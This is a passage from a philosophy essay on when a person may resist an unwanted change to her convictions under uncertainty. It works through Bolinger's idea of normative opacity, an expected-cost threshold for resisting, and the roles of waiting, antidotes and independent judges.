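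Alishan gave no such signal, and neither did the Black man in another of Bolinger's cases. He hurries in from the rain towards a cash machine and reaches for his wallet, and a nervous woman takes him for a robber and uses a stun gun on him. Local crime statistics may support her fear, but they don't make it fair for him to suffer for it.

Bolinger, who now publishes as Renée Jørgensen, has since written a book on such problems, *Rewriting Rights* (2025). In it, she uses the term *normative opacity* for uncertainty about whether someone has changed what others may do to them, for example by consenting or attacking. According to a summary from the American Council of Learned Societies, she thinks it unjust to judge people's mistakes one person at a time. She asks which norms would best coordinate everyone who is trying to avoid making such mistakes or suffering from them.

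No settled signals exist for interference with minds, so Ines has little to go on. If doctors always showed a neighbour their identification and let her telephone the hospital, a man who refused to do either would have a weaker complaint about being taken for the fanatic. This extends Bolinger's account, which concerns physical attacks.

### Judging a change by the values it would change

Fear can distort anyone's judgement of a stranger, but Ines has a further problem even if she knows the man is a doctor. Whether he may replace her convictions depends partly on how much they matter, and she uses those same convictions to judge this. If her religion teaches that nothing matters more than faith, she will think that 100 lives are not enough to justify replacing her faith, whether or not that is true.

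The problem is worse when the target's values are the reason for changing them. A man who bombs laboratories because he thinks animal research is murder will be certain that his guards may not remove this belief, since he thinks his bombs save lives. But a dissident whom a tyrant wants to make loyal will be just as certain, and she will be right. Such certainty is poor evidence that the interference is unjustified, because the target is about equally likely to feel it whether or not the interference is justified.

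Suppose an outsider thinks a proposed change has a 50% chance of being justified. Suppose also that the target would object to 99 in 100 unjustified changes of this sort and to 90 in 100 justified ones. Learning that she objects should lower the outsider's estimate only to about 48%. Her refusal still matters morally, because it is her mind, but it is very weak evidence that the change is unjustified.

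Other things she knows may be much better evidence. If Ines has looked into the wards and found them empty, that should convince people who reject her religion too, and it would still convince her after the release. It would help her to ask which of her reasons she would still accept once the aerosol had changed her. A reason that passes this test doesn't depend on the convictions at stake. The test isn't perfect, since the dissident's belief that the tyrant is evil would fail it even though it is true.

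The doctor's confidence may be no more reliable than Ines's, since he has met the patients and will bear none of her loss. If he thinks her religion is nonsense, he may even see the loss as a benefit. He could also be misled if the neighbours he has already changed thank him, because they now have the convictions that the aerosol gave them. Van der Vossen thinks that a blameless bias can excuse acting on a false belief but can't justify it. That applies equally to the doctor and Ines.

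### A threshold for resisting

Ines still has to decide what to do about the vent, and she might try comparing the risks. Let *p* be the chance that the interference is justified, *W* the moral cost of submitting to an unjustified change, and *L* the moral cost of stopping a justified one. If she submits, she makes a mistake only if the change is unjustified, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. If she resists, she makes a mistake only if the change is justified, so the expected cost is *pL*. Resisting has the lower expected cost when

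*p* < *W* / (*W* + *L*).

The numbers here are invented. If *W* is 10 and *L* is 40, perhaps because the change is mild and many lives depend on it, she should resist only if *p* is below 0.2. If *W* is 40 and *L* is 10, because she would lose her central convictions and few lives depend on it, she should resist whenever *p* is below 0.8. If *p* is 0.5, she should submit in the first case and resist in the second. Lowering *p* to 0.48 because she feels certain would not change what she should do in either case.

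Defenders of rights have good reason to reject such a simple rule. Van der Vossen supposes there is a 90% chance that Vince is liable to be killed, and that this is enough to justify killing him to save some innocent people. He compares this with a case in which Annie knows that 90 people in a group of 100 are about to kill five innocents and the other ten are harmless. She clearly may not kill one of the 100 at random, though the expected value is the same. One explanation is that a statistic about a group doesn't justify harming any particular member. If so, Ines may not injure the man on the intercom just because nine in ten such callers are fanatics.

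The formula also counts an injury to an innocent doctor as just another loss in *L*, but he has a claim against being injured that a small difference in expected loss shouldn't override. If Ines has an agent-relative permission, she may use a higher *W* than a stranger would, so she might be free to shut the vent when a passer-by with the same evidence would have to leave it open. Philosophers are still working out how principles about rights apply to risk, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Seth Lazar among those who have written about this question.

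The formula is at most a rough guide to whether Ines may shut the vent. She doesn't need it to justify wearing a mask, which does the patients no harm, and it isn't enough to justify breaking the man's arm. Whether force is necessary also depends on her evidence. A mask hidden behind a cupboard doesn't make force unnecessary if she has no reason to think it is there. If she knows of a mask that works seven times in ten, and breaking his arm would work nine times in ten, she should probably rely on the mask, especially since he may be a doctor.

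### Waiting, reversing the change and asking a judge

Ines may be able to shut the vent temporarily instead of submitting or stopping the release for good. Suppose again that *W* is 10 and *L* is 40, that an hour is enough for her to find out for certain who the man is, and that making the patients wait that long has a moral weight of 1. Shutting the vent for that hour is then better than submitting unless *p* is above about 0.91, and better than shutting it permanently if there is any chance that he is a doctor. Bolinger's account also supports waiting, because it doesn't permit people to act on a mere signal when better evidence is easy to get. The doctor has the same reason to wait, and he should let Ines see the wards. But she can't keep asking for another hour while the patients get worse.

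If an antidote exists, submitting by mistake is less serious. If this reduces *W* from 10 to 2, while *L* stays at 40 because nobody can revive the patients, the threshold falls from 0.2 to just under 0.05. However, Ines would probably not want the antidote after the release. She would have to leave it and instructions with a friend, who might have to give it to her over her objections. That would change her values against her wishes at the time, although she had asked for it earlier. An antidote that nobody would be willing to use shouldn't lower *W*.

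An independent judge could help more. Suppose the judge gets nine cases in ten right, whether or not the change is justified. If the odds were even beforehand, a ruling for the doctor raises *p* to 0.9 and a ruling for Ines lowers it to 0.1. On the formula, she should submit if she loses, even if her threshold is 0.8, and may resist if she wins, even if it is only 0.2. This illustrates Raz's reason for deferring to a better judge. Bolinger gives another reason for a public decision: a state that leaves everyone to decide alone when to use force fails to protect people whom others wrongly suspect.

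A judge who shared the doctor's low opinion of Ines's religion would tend to repeat his mistakes, so the judge's agreement would be much weaker evidence that he was right. Ines may be inclined to trust only members of her own faith. If there is time, she and the doctor should agree on a judge before either of them knows how the judge will rule.
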